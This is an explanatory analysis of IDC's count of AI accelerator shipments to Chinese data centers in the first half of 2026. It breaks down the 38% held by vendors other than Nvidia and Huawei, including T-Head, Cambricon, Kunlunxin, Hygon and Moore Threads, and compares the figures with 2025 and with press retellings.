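# China's AI chipmakers other than Huawei in IDC's market data for the first half of 2026

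## What did IDC count, and how did the figures become public?

International Data Corporation (IDC), a technology market research firm, counted the AI accelerators that vendors shipped to China's data centers from January to June 2026. The news agency Reuters reported on the count in October 2026. Nvidia, the American market leader, had 34% of roughly two million units, and Huawei, its largest Chinese rival, had 28%. The other 38%, about 758,000 units, came from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Hygon, Moore Threads and smaller suppliers. That share also includes any units the American company AMD shipped to China.

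An AI accelerator is a data center processor used to train AI models on data or to run trained models for users, which is called inference. Both tasks consist largely of huge numbers of simple calculations, and an accelerator does many of them in parallel. Most vendors only design their chips and have them made by a foundry, such as SMIC in Shanghai or TSMC in Taiwan. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. The finished accelerator goes onto a card or module, and several of these go into a server. A supernode connects many accelerators so closely that they work as one large machine.

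T-Head and Kunlunxin each belong to an internet company and design chips first for that company's data centers. Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads are independent chipmakers that mainly sell chips to others.

In ordinary trade usage, a shipment is a unit that a vendor delivered during the period, including units not yet installed but excluding orders for later delivery. The press accounts do not give IDC's own definition, and this gap matters most for in-house chips. A Kunlunxin chip that goes into a Baidu data center may never be sold to an outside buyer, and the coverage does not specify when such a chip is counted. A vendor's unit share is its shipments divided by all vendors' shipments, so a modest inference chip counts as much as the most powerful training chip. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) points out that units measure neither computing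 capacity nor revenue.

### From IDC's report to the press

The figures became public when Reuters, which had seen IDC's report, wrote about it on 13 October. The full table is not public. IDC publishes summaries of some of its work, but no such release on China's accelerators has surfaced. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), for example, gave the main results of the firm's quarterly server tracker: worldwide revenue of $122.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which $68.9 billion came from servers with GPUs.

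Most later coverage is based on that one story. 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026), on a Chinese news portal, summarized it the same day. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) followed in English on 14 October and linked to a copy of the Reuters text on Investing.com. 劉 (2026) published the fullest retelling, *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, on the Taiwanese site Newtalk a week after the original.

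On 14 October the Southern Metropolis Daily, of Guangzhou, ran an article that also appeared on a finance portal, as 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). Its reporter had seen IDC's unit figures and gave some that the Reuters retellings lack: 133,000 for T-Head, and between 50,000 and 100,000 each for Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads. The article and the Reuters reports have the same totals for Nvidia and Huawei, and 133,000 units is 6.6% of the market, which rounds to the 7% that Reuters reported for T-Head. This agreement is good evidence that journalists copied IDC's numbers correctly, but not that IDC counted correctly, because both newsrooms relied on IDC's data.

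The figures became less accurate as others repeated them. *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, said IDC had "disclosed" the data, as if the firm had published them. It added Huawei's 28%, T-Head's 7% and Kunlunxin's 4%, and correctly noted that the total of 39% exceeds Nvidia's 34%. The page's summary line left out Huawei, so T-Head and Kunlunxin appear to outsell Nvidia on their own, though their combined share is only 11%.

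By the end of October, the figures had appeared in advertising. 中金在线's *国产AI芯片份额攀升 市场竞争转向系统级能力* (2026) credits them to IDC via Reuters and uses them to introduce the products of the chip company 中昊芯英. 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026), published on 26 November, attributes the figures to IDC alone and calls Huawei a "domestic company" without naming it. It also wrongly expands the initials IDC into the Chinese phrase for "internet data center". The same article puts the Chinese vendors' combined share at about 64%, a figure that does not appear in the October accounts by 凤凰网, TechNode and 劉. It may come from IDC's table, but the article does not show how.

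### The market total

According to 劉, vendors shipped 2.008 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. The last column of the table gives figures for the first half of 2025, calculated from IDC's growth rates.

| | Jan–June 2026 | Change on the year | Implied Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators | 2,008,000 | about +5% (derived) | about 1.9 million |
| GPUs | 991,000 | −26% | about 1.34 million |
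| Non-GPU accelerators | 1,016,000 | almost +80% | about 570,000 |
| Nvidia | 678,000 | −44% | about 1.21 million |
| Huawei | 572,000 | not published as a rate | more than 300,000 (as reported) |
| All other vendors | 758,000 | at least +80% (derived) | at most about 420,000 |

The market barely grew. Nvidia, which faced American export controls and Chinese import approvals, shipped some 530,000 fewer units than a year earlier, and other vendors more than made up the difference. The vendors behind the 38% together added well over 300,000 units, more than Huawei, which drew most of the headlines but added at most 272,000. This comparison depends on rounded growth rates, but it holds across the whole range that the rounding allows.

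IDC tracks 11 Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, and nine of them shipped more in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025.

IDC expected shipments to be much higher in the second half of 2026 than in the first. It forecast that shipments for the whole year would rise by 19%, even as GPU shipments fell by 9%. The 19% is measured against the 2025 count, which was about 4 million units according to the Reuters story of 1 April 2026, published by Khaleej Times as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). A 19% rise would bring the 2026 total to nearly 4.8 million, of which about 2.75 million would have to ship between July and December.

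### GPUs and non-GPU accelerators

IDC sorts accelerators into GPUs and non-GPU accelerators. GPUs, or graphics processing units, began as chips for drawing images on screens. They are now general processors for parallel work and remain the most common choice for training. Non-GPU accelerators are designed more narrowly for AI calculations. In the first half of 2026, they outnumbered GPUs for the first time.

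The lead was 25,000 units, little more than 1% of the market, so moving a single mid-sized vendor from one class to the other would reverse it. The coverage is clear about four companies. IDC counts Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon as makers of non-GPU accelerators and gives their combined share of that class as 95%.

The 95% does not match the unit figures. Huawei's 572,000 units and T-Head's 133,000 are known. Cambricon's 5% of the whole market and Kunlunxin's 4%, combined with the ranges in the Southern Metropolis Daily, give 90,000 to 100,000 units for Cambricon and 70,000 to 90,000 for Kunlunxin. The four companies' total is therefore 865,000 to 895,000 units, or 85% to 88% of the class, while 95% would be about 965,000. The percentage may not refer to units, since 劉 wrote of 95% of the non-GPU "market", which could mean revenue, although Radar Digital and 虎嗅网 both wrote of shipments.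 It is also possible that one of the published numbers is wrong.

The discrepancy also makes it harder to tell whether IDC counted Hygon's and Moore Threads' chips as GPUs or non-GPU accelerators, which none of these accounts states. If the 95% were a true share of units, only about 51,000 non-GPU accelerators would remain for everyone else. Hygon's 3% of the market is about 60,000 units and Moore Threads shipped at least 50,000, so the non-GPU class could not include both. If the four leaders held 85% to 88% instead, there would be room for both. Both companies probably belong in the GPU class, because Moore Threads markets its chips as GPUs and Hygon's accelerators follow a GPU-like design.

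Nvidia accounts for the entire decline in GPUs. Subtracting its 678,000 units from the 991,000 total leaves 313,000 from AMD and Chinese makers. The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 leaves roughly 130,000, so GPUs from makers other than Nvidia more than doubled while total GPU units fell by a quarter.

The two classes do not separate training chips from inference chips. Huawei makes up 56% of the non-GPU class and sells chips for both purposes. According to 虎嗅网, its 950PR chip is meant for inference and its 950DT for training, and supernodes with the 950DT were due to ship in volume around the end of 2026. Huawei also counted more than 40 models trained on its Ascend chips from the start.

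Other writers don't separate GPUs from other accelerators the way IDC does. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* called all 1.65 million Chinese accelerators in IDC's 2025 count "AI GPUs", although Huawei's made up about half of them. The November article on 中金在线 repeats IDC's nearly even split but also gives GPUs 89% of China's AI chip market, citing only "public information". Both statements can be true only if they use different periods, measures or definitions of a GPU, and the article doesn't explain the discrepancy.

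### What the coverage leaves out

The largest gap concerns Nvidia. 凤凰网 noted that IDC did not specify which products make up the 34%, or whether they include the B200 and B300. Both chips belong to Blackwell, the most advanced Nvidia generation mentioned in the coverage. The Southern Metropolis Daily reported that Blackwell chips cannot enter China through compliant channels. Nvidia has permission to export the older H200 and has delivered some to Chinese customers, but its executives put the revenue at less than 1% of the company's data-center sales. It is therefore unclear what most of the 678,000 units were. If IDC included Blackwell chips, it was estimating a trade that leaves few official records, and its figure for Nvidia would be much less reliable than its figure for a company such as Cambricon.

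Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, raised a similar doubt in mid-September. He told reporters that Nvidia's share in China is hard to count, but that by the data Huawei could gather, its Ascend chips had probably overtaken Nvidia already. Xu had an obvious interest in the claim and gave no numbers. Still, the Nvidia figure is the weakest in the table, and an error in it would change every other vendor's share. If IDC had missed 200,000 Nvidia chips, the 38% would fall to about 34% with no change in Chinese companies' shipments.

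The coverage also names only six of the 11 Chinese chipmakers and does not identify the two whose shipments did not grow. Nor does it explain how IDC collects its numbers. The Reuters story in April described the 2025 data as covering the "AI accelerator server market", which suggests that IDC may count accelerators through the servers that contain them, in line with its regular tracking of server sales, but this is a guess based on one phrase. Attribution evidently caused some difficulty even then, as the version by Pan and Chen (2026) opens with a note that it "corrects to clarify attribution".

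### Chips, cards and accelerators

A final problem is the unit of counting. A chip is the processor and a card is the board that carries it, but some cards carry more than one chip. A vendor that puts two chips on each card would have twice as many units in a count of chips as in a count of cards.

Journalists have used "chips" and "cards" as if they were interchangeable. The April story by Pan and Chen gave the 2025 total in "AI accelerator cards". The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, which retold that story, gave Huawei's shipments in chips and T-Head's in cards in the same sentence. The choice is easier to see in Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that fits the object. 凤凰网 and 劉 counted the 2026 shipments with the word for small, roundish things, which suits chips. The Southern Metropolis Daily used a word for "pieces" for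 Nvidia, Huawei and T-Head, then switched to "cards" for the next four vendors. The November article on 中金在线 gives the 2025 figures in cards and those for the first half of 2026 in chips.

If IDC itself had changed its unit between the two reports, the change should show in the figures for the first half of 2025, which both reports cover. The October figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.21 million units in those six months, or 55% of the roughly 2.2 million that the April figures give for the full year. For the whole market, the proportion is about 48%. Huawei's is lower, at "more than 300,000" of 812,000, which is consistent with its rising shipments. These ratios don't suggest a change of unit, and the mixed vocabulary is most likely loose writing. However, the check works only for large numbers, because a vendor with 60,000 units could have been counted in chips in one report and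 in cards in the other with little effect on the totals.

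## How does the 38% divide among the other vendors?

Five named companies account for 52% to 61% of the 38%. Alibaba's T-Head is the largest, with 133,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, ahead of Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads. No vendor figures have appeared for the remaining units, roughly 295,000 to 365,000, which make up 15% to 18% of the whole market and are more than twice T-Head's total.

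The table below gives the shares from the Reuters story, as TechNode and others repeated them. The reported units come from the Southern Metropolis Daily, and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Vendor | Share of market | Reported units | Possible units | Part of the 758,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | 7% | 133,000 | 133,000 | 18% |
| Cambricon | 5% | 50,000–100,000 | 90,000–100,000 | 12–13% |
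| Kunlunxin | 4% | 50,000–100,000 | 70,000–90,000 | 9–12% |
| Hygon | 3% | 50,000–100,000 | 50,000–70,000 | 7–9% |
| Moore Threads | not published | 50,000–100,000 | 50,000–70,000 | 7–9% |
| Unnamed remainder | 15–18% (derived) | none | 295,000–365,000 | 39–48% |

### How rounding limits the unit figures

A published share of 5% can mean anything from 4.5% to 5.5%. One percentage point of this market is about 20,000 units, so Cambricon's 5% is 90,000 to 110,000 accelerators. The Southern Metropolis Daily put the company below 100,000, which rules out the upper half of that range. Kunlunxin's 4% is 70,000 to 90,000 units, and Hygon's 3% is 50,000 to 70,000. The newspaper's band does not narrow either of these ranges because both lie within it.

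This method assumes that Reuters rounded to the nearest whole percent, which is supported by the figures for the three vendors with exact unit counts. Nvidia's units are 33.8% of the market, Huawei's just under 28.5% and T-Head's 6.6%, and the published shares are 34%, 28% and 7%. If Reuters had dropped the decimals, Nvidia would have had 33% and T-Head 6%.

A second assumption is that Reuters and the newspaper used the same unit, although the newspaper gave its band in "cards". If Reuters counted chips and each Kunlunxin or Hygon card carried two, Kunlunxin would have shipped at most 45,000 cards and Hygon at most 35,000, both below the band. Cambricon could still have shipped slightly more than 50,000 two-chip cards, but it would then probably not have come first in the newspaper's list of the four.

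Moore Threads' figure is the least certain of the five because Reuters gave no share for it. The Southern Metropolis Daily named it after Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, which are in descending order of share. If the whole list follows that order, Moore Threads shipped no more than Hygon, so between 50,000 and 70,000 units. The Reuters list also suggests this, because it stops at Hygon's 3%, and a company with 80,000 units would have had 4% and been listed ahead of Hygon. Without the assumption about order, the only upper limit for Moore Threads is the band's 100,000.

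The order of the first four vendors is firm because the low end of each vendor's range is at or above the high end of the next one's. T-Head shipped at least a third more than Cambricon but less than a quarter as much as Huawei.

### The unnamed remainder

T-Head shipped 133,000 of the 758,000 units, which leaves 625,000. Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads together shipped between 260,000 and 330,000, so all other vendors shipped 295,000 to 365,000. The published percentages give a similar result. T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon account for 19 of the 38 percentage points and Moore Threads for about three more, which leaves about 16 for everyone else.

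Some of these units came from Chinese companies. IDC tracks 11 Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and the five vendors in the table. The Southern Metropolis Daily placed only four companies between 50,000 and 100,000 units. If it left nobody out, the other five tracked companies each shipped fewer than 50,000 units, or fewer than 250,000 together. Because that total is less than the smallest possible remainder, at least about 45,000 units must then have come from AMD or from vendors outside IDC's 11.

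This minimum could change if the assumptions behind it are wrong. The newspaper's band may be approximate, so Cambricon could have shipped slightly more than 100,000 units. Moore Threads may also have shipped more than Hygon.

| Assumption | Unnamed remainder | Minimum from AMD or untracked vendors |
|---|---|---|
| All ranges as in the first table | 295,000–365,000 | 45,000 |
| Cambricon up to 110,000 | 285,000–365,000 | 35,000 |
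| Moore Threads up to 100,000 | 265,000–365,000 | 15,000 |
| Both | 255,000–365,000 | 5,000 |

The remainder is at least about an eighth of the market in every case. The minimum for AMD and untracked vendors is close to zero in the last row, and it would be zero if one or two of the five unnamed companies had shipped more than 50,000 units. But the table assumes that all five came close to 50,000, which is generous. If they averaged 25,000 instead, AMD and untracked vendors would have supplied 170,000 to 240,000 units under the first set of assumptions.

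AMD's share in 2025 offers some guidance. According to IDC figures reported by The Decoder, Nvidia had 55% of the market that year, Chinese vendors nearly 41% and AMD 4%. These shares add up to about 100%, which leaves almost nothing for other foreign suppliers. AMD's 4% was about 160,000 units, or an average of 80,000 per half-year.

If AMD kept up that pace in early 2026, other companies shipped 215,000 to 285,000 of the remaining units. That averages 43,000 to 57,000 for each of five companies, which is high for vendors that should all rank below Moore Threads. Several of them may have been nearly as large as Moore Threads, AMD may have shipped more than before, or IDC's total may include Chinese vendors beyond the eleven. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

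AMD is unlikely to account for the whole remainder, because its data-center accelerators are GPUs and the remainder probably includes both of IDC's classes, GPU and non-GPU. Subtracting shipments by Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin leaves about 121,000 to 151,000 non-GPU accelerators. If Hygon and Moore Threads belong in the GPU class, as seems likely, unnamed companies shipped those accelerators, and AMD and unnamed Chinese makers together shipped 173,000 to 213,000 GPUs.

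It is therefore wrong to call the 38% a Chinese share. Named Chinese companies account for 20 to 23 of the 38 points in the published figures. The five unnamed Chinese companies that IDC also tracks surely add to that, but nobody has published by how much.

### Does the press coverage agree with these figures?

**The 95% of non-GPU accelerators.** 劉 and Radar Digital both reported that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon hold 95% of the non-GPU class, but they hold only 85% to 88% by the unit figures. If IDC's figure included a fifth company that the press dropped, it was most likely Hygon, the next largest vendor. Adding Hygon's 50,000 to 70,000 units brings the group's share to between 90% and 95%, which would match the claim only if Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon were all at or near the top of their ranges. Neither account includes Hygon in the group, and its accelerators probably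 belong in the GPU class anyway.

The original claim doesn't fit the unit figures, even allowing for rounding. For the four companies to reach 95%, Cambricon and Kunlunxin would need about 260,000 units between them, or 13% of the whole market, but their published shares add up to 10% at most. The 95% can fit the vendor figures if it refers to revenue and the four companies' chips cost more than those of smaller suppliers.

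T-Head and Kunlunxin together shipped 203,000 to 223,000 units, at most a third of Nvidia's 678,000, so the summary on 虎嗅网 was wrong to place them ahead of Nvidia. The mistake probably came from the article itself, where the Chinese word for "together" can refer to Huawei, T-Head and Kunlunxin or only to the last two.

The claim is true if Huawei is included, even without Kunlunxin, because Huawei and T-Head alone shipped 705,000 units, 27,000 more than Nvidia. Without Huawei, the five vendors in the first table shipped at most 463,000 units combined.

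中金在线 put Chinese vendors' share of the market at 64% for the first half of 2026, with five major vendors holding about 47% together. The 47% is the sum of the published shares of Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon. The press accounts give no similar breakdown for the 64%, but it is consistent with the unit figures. Huawei and the five vendors in the table shipped 965,000 to 1,035,000 units, or 48% to 52% of the market, and all vendors except Nvidia shipped 66%, so the Chinese share must lie between those two figures.

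If Chinese vendors held 64% of the market, only about two points would remain for AMD and any other foreign supplier apart from Nvidia, or 35,000 to 55,000 units allowing for rounding. That is about half of AMD's 4% share in 2025. If AMD had kept that 4%, the Chinese share would be about 62%, so the 64% is plausible, whatever its origin. A Chinese majority is better supported, because even at the low end, the five unnamed companies would need only about 39,000 units between them to bring the Chinese total to half.

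The figure is also a poor guide to how far China can do without foreign chips. The same 中金在线 article forecasts that Chinese self-sufficiency in AI chips will rise only to somewhat above 40% in 2026, but does not explain how that measure differs from the 64%.

### In-house chips and independent chipmakers

The two in-house suppliers, T-Head and Kunlunxin, together have about 11% of the market, as do the three named independents, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads. The in-house suppliers shipped 203,000 to 223,000 accelerators and the independents 190,000 to 240,000, so either group could be larger.

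| | T-Head and Kunlunxin | Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 203,000–223,000 | 190,000–240,000 |
| Share of market | 10–11% | 9–12% |
| Largest vendor's part of the group | T-Head, 60–66% | Cambricon, 39–50% |

The in-house group depends much more on one company, T-Head. Without it, the group would have only Kunlunxin's 70,000 to 90,000 units, fewer than Cambricon alone shipped. The independents are closer to one another in size, and even the smallest shipped at least half as many units as Cambricon.

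According to IDC, as 劉 reported, government agencies, internet companies and telecom operators have all adopted non-GPU accelerators from the four leading makers, which include T-Head and Kunlunxin. Some of the 11% therefore went to outside customers, but the unit figures do not separate those sales from chips for the parent companies, Alibaba and Baidu.

An independent chipmaker can still depend on one customer for most of its revenue. Enflame, which may be in the unnamed remainder, earned about 84% of its 2025 revenue from Tencent, its largest shareholder, as 虎嗅网 reported from the company's prospectus. The named vendors' share is split evenly between in-house and independent suppliers, but the remainder is larger than either group, so the even split may not hold for the 38% as a whole.

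## How did each vendor's share change from 2025?

Vendors other than Nvidia and Huawei held about 25% of China's AI accelerator market in 2025 and 38% in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's T-Head's share stayed at 6.6%, while Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon each gained roughly 0.5 to 2 percentage points. The remaining 8 to 10 of the 13 points went to Moore Threads, AMD and other companies for which few figures are public.

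### IDC's figures for 2025

The April 2026 Reuters story, printed in Khaleej Times, gives unit figures for six of the vendors included in the 2025 total of about 4 million cards. For Hygon and two GPU startups, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, it gives only percentages of the Chinese vendors' combined 1.65 million cards. Chinese vendors had 41% of the market, so Hygon's 5% of their total was about 2% of the whole market.

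| Vendor | Units in 2025 | Part of Chinese total | Share of market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | – | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 49% | 20% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 16% | 6.6% |
| AMD | 160,000 | – | 4.0% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 7% | 2.9% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 7% | 2.9% |
| Hygon | about 82,000 | 5% | 2.1% |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | 4% | 1.6% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | 3% | 1.2% |
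| Other Chinese vendors | 118,000–168,000 | 7–10% | 3–4% |

The last row is the 1.65 million minus the named Chinese vendors. It is a range because the three percentages are rounded. It presumably includes Moore Threads, which the April story does not mention.

Tom's Hardware gave T-Head 256,000 units for the same year, probably because two digits were swapped. The lower number would put T-Head's 2025 share at 6.4% and change its result from flat to a small gain, but it wouldn't affect any other conclusion here.

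### Each vendor against half of 2025

Halving the 2025 figures is the simplest way to compare them with the first half of 2026. Half of the 2025 total is 2.005 million units, almost the same as the 2.008 million that vendors shipped in the first six months of 2026. A vendor that shipped 50% more units than half its 2025 total therefore also raised its share by about half.

| Vendor | Share in 2025 | Share, Jan–June 2026 | Half of 2025 units | Units, Jan–June 2026 | Change in units |
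|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% | 1,100,000 | 678,000 | −38% |
| Huawei | 20% | 28% | 406,000 | 572,000 | +41% |
| T-Head | 6.6% | 6.6% | 132,500 | 133,000 | about 0 |
| Cambricon | 2.9% | 5% | 58,000 | 90,000–100,000 | +55% to +72% |
| Kunlunxin | 2.9% | 4% | 58,000 | 70,000–90,000 | +21% to +55% |
| Hygon | 2.1% | 3% | about 41,000 | 50,000–70,000 | +10% to +89% |
| All others, including AMD | 10% | 18–21% | about 209,000 | 365,000–415,000 | +70% to +100% |

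Nvidia lost 21 points of share. Huawei gained 8 of them and everyone else 13.

T-Head is still the largest Chinese vendor after Huawei, but it did not gain from Nvidia's retreat on this measure. It shipped 265,000 units in 2025, so it must have shipped at least 132,500 in one half of that year. It shipped 133,000 in the first half of 2026, which means its shipments hardly grew, and may have fallen, compared with at least one half of 2025.

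Cambricon's growth is the clearest among the smaller named vendors. It tied with Kunlunxin in 2025 but pulled ahead in the first half of 2026, when it shipped 78% to 86% of its full-year 2025 volume. Kunlunxin shipped 60% to 78% of its 2025 volume in the same period.

Hygon's reported share rose by nearly half, from 2.1% to 3%. Its actual increase is harder to measure because both percentages are rounded. Hygon's units may have risen by as little as 10% or almost doubled.

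### The gain outside the four named vendors

T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together rose from 14% or 15% of the market to between 17% and 20%. All other vendors except Nvidia and Huawei rose from about 10% to between 18% and 21%. Vendors whose shares Reuters did not report in October therefore accounted for 60% to 80% of the two groups' combined gain.

These vendors shipped an average of about 209,000 accelerators per half-year in 2025. Of those, AMD supplied 80,000, MetaX about 33,000, Iluvatar CoreX about 25,000, and Chinese companies not included in the April story about 71,000. The whole group shipped at least 365,000 in the first half of 2026.

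Moore Threads probably shipped 50,000 to 70,000 units, which accounts for part of the increase. The Southern Metropolis Daily did not name MetaX or Iluvatar CoreX among the companies that shipped more than 50,000, so the two probably shipped fewer than 100,000 combined. If so, and if AMD stayed at 80,000, at least 185,000 units came from Moore Threads and the other vendors that the April story left out. Those vendors shipped at most 84,000 in an average half of 2025, so their volume would have more than doubled. If AMD's shipments jumped, the small Chinese companies would have shipped fewer units than this estimate, but no 2026 figure for AMD is public.

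If Chinese vendors had 64% of the market in early 2026, as 中金在线 published, the small vendors would have grown even more. Huawei and the four named vendors went from 35% of the market to 47%, so all other Chinese vendors would have gone from 6% to 17%, or from about 130,000 units in an average half to more than 300,000. A lower Chinese share would only move units from small Chinese companies to AMD or other foreign suppliers, and the gain outside the four named vendors would be the same.

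### Reconstructing the first half of 2025

The first half of 2025 would be a better baseline than half the full-year figure, which hides any change within the year. Based on IDC's growth rates, the market in that half was about 1.91 million units, of which Nvidia shipped about 1.21 million.

Vendors other than Nvidia shipped the remaining 700,000 or so units. TechNode gave Huawei's part as "more than 300,000", and the Chinese phrase that 劉 used covers anything from 300,000 to just under 400,000. Given that range and the rounding in the growth rates, vendors other than Nvidia and Huawei shipped between 270,000 and 420,000 units. That was about 20% of the market if Huawei shipped only slightly more than 300,000, and as little as 14% if it shipped close to 400,000.

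Subtracting these results from IDC's totals for 2025 gives estimates for the second half of that year.

| | Jan–June 2025 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators | 1.91 million | 2.10 million | 2.01 million |
| Nvidia | 1.21 million (63%) | 0.99 million (47%) | 0.68 million (34%) |
| Huawei | 300,000–400,000 (16–21%) | 410,000–510,000 (20–24%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| All other vendors | 270,000–420,000 (14–22%) | 580,000–730,000 (28–35%) | 758,000 (38%) |

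The middle column combines two IDC reports, so it would be wrong if IDC revised its 2025 data between them. The October coverage gives no market total for the first half of 2025 to check the column against. IDC's own publication on that half would allow a direct check if it gave unit figures. The column is consistent with the April figures, since it splits the year's total into two halves of similar size and leaves a plausible second-half figure for every group.

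By these numbers, the smaller vendors made most of their gains during 2025. Their shipments rose by at least 38% from the first half of that year to the second, and may have more than doubled. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, they rose by between 4% and 31%. Their share kept rising partly because Nvidia's shipments fell by about 300,000 more.

The full year is therefore an imperfect baseline. The smaller vendors' shipments in the first half of 2026 were 52% higher than half their 2025 total, and at least 80%, perhaps 180%, higher than in the first half of 2025. Comparing their 38% share with the full-year 25% underestimates the change over twelve months and overestimates how much of it happened in 2026.

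Seasonal patterns may also distort the comparison. The second half of 2025 was about 10% larger than the first, and IDC's forecast for 2026 implies a much wider gap between the two halves. If buyers in China regularly take more deliveries late in the year, comparing a first half with a yearly average will make vendors look weaker than they are.

Long-term growth has a similar effect on monetary figures. Caixin Global (2026) reported that IDC valued China's market for accelerated servers, which hold these chips, at $37.7 billion in 2025 and projected that it would reach $150.1 billion in 2030. That implies growth of more than 30% a year. At that rate, the average for a year is well below the level at the end of the year.

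T-Head's shipments may have grown or fallen, depending on which half of 2025 is the baseline. The smaller vendors as a group shipped 27% to 42% of their 2025 volume in the first half. If T-Head did the same, it shipped 70,000 to 110,000 units in that half and 155,000 to 195,000 in the second. Its 133,000 units in the first half of 2026 would then be solid growth from a year earlier but a sharp fall from the previous six months. T-Head's deliveries may have followed a different pattern, though, because most of them could depend on the building plans of a single company, its parent.

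### Real growth or a wider count?

The smaller vendors' gain could be real growth, or it could come partly from a change in what IDC counts. IDC might have started tracking more companies, or including cheaper inference cards that it previously left out.

Differences in definition can change these numbers a lot. The Taiwanese technology publisher DIGITIMES (2026) counts only high-end cloud accelerators. In April it estimated that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million of them in 2026, 136% more than the year before. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, compared with IDC's 1.65 million. Some of the 750,000 gap may come from different estimates for the same chips, but much of it probably comes from products that only IDC counts. The vendors outside the four named ones shipped only 150,000 to 210,000 more units in the first half of 2026 than in an average half of 2025, so a modest change in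 IDC's definition could account for the whole increase.

The press accounts are consistent with such a change. The April story named seven Chinese vendors but did not give the total IDC tracked, while the October accounts mention 11 and name six. Only IDC and its clients can check whether the two reports cover the same companies.

Still, real growth is a better explanation for most of the rise. Research firms usually recalculate the earlier period when they change a definition, so their growth rates compare periods counted the same way. If IDC did so, none of the smaller vendors' increase of at least 80% came from a broader definition.

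The figures also show no sign of a wider definition applied to both years. That would have raised the reconstructed figure for the first half of 2025 but not the full-year total published in April, making the first half an unusually large part of that total. For the smaller vendors, the first half was well under half of their total for the year.

IDC could instead have added companies or products in 2026 without recalculating its 2025 figures. This would have raised the smaller vendors' total between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, when it rose by only 30,000 to 180,000 units. Unless their real shipments fell between those two periods, a wider count can explain at most 180,000 units of the gain over the year, which was at least 340,000.

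Shipments of GPUs from vendors other than Nvidia rose similarly, from about 130,000 in the first half of 2025 to 313,000 in the first half of 2026. AMD, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX shipped about 360,000 accelerators in all of 2025. IDC probably classes Hygon's chips as GPUs, and if so, at least 185,000 of the 360,000, and probably about 230,000, shipped in the second half. The increase was therefore well under way before the first half of 2026, the period that the October report added.

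Company accounts support this for at least one vendor. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) reported that Moore Threads' revenue for January to June was 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million), more than in all of 2025, and that other Chinese GPU companies also made gains. If Moore Threads earned the same revenue per accelerator in both years, its 50,000 to 70,000 units in early 2026 would compare with about 20,000 to 28,000 a year earlier. This estimate is rough because prices and products change, but it is consistent with Moore Threads' absence from the April story, in which the smallest vendor named was Iluvatar CoreX, with about 50,000 units for the full year.

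A wider count is still most plausible for the smallest companies, which show the steepest apparent growth and have no published unit figures for 2026.

### Which two vendors did not grow?

Two of the 11 Chinese chipmakers in IDC's data did not grow, but no press account names them. Most vendors' own figures for the first half of 2025 are not public. Among the Chinese companies, only Huawei has a public figure, and it is a lower bound, "more than 300,000".

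Judging by their 2025 totals, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon probably each shipped more units in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Cambricon shipped at least 90,000 units in the first half of 2026. If its shipments didn't grow, it must have shipped at least that many of its 116,000 units for 2025 by the end of June that year. Kunlunxin would have had to ship at least 60% of its 2025 total by then, and Hygon at least 55%. The smaller vendors as a group shipped at most 42% of theirs in those six months. Moore Threads' revenue also makes a decline in its shipments unlikely.

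T-Head is harder to rule out, because it would be one of the two vendors that did not grow if its first half of 2025 was even slightly stronger than its second. The Southern Metropolis Daily wrote that Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei had generally grown sharply, which allows for exceptions and does not say whether T-Head was one. The other candidates are the five tracked companies that the October coverage does not name. If both vendors are in that group, the other three must have grown even faster to produce the gain outside the named vendors, unless much of it came from AMD or from companies that are not among the 11 IDC lists.

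## What lies behind the shares of Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin?

Most of the accelerators counted in T-Head's 7% share and Kunlunxin's 4% probably went into data centers run by their parent companies, Alibaba and Baidu. Outside customers use many of these chips, but they often rent them from the parent's cloud business. Both units have filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, but neither has published a prospectus yet, so the available sales figures come from the parents, banks and the press. Some of these figures conflict.

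### From the parent's data center to outside buyers

The parent company first runs its chip on its own models and services, where it can find faults and rewrite software without losing customers. Its cloud business then rents the chip to outside customers, and the group may later sell cards, servers or supernodes for customers' own data centers. 虎嗅网 described Alibaba and Baidu as following this path and compared them with Amazon, which designed chips to cut its cloud costs and then offered them to AI companies.

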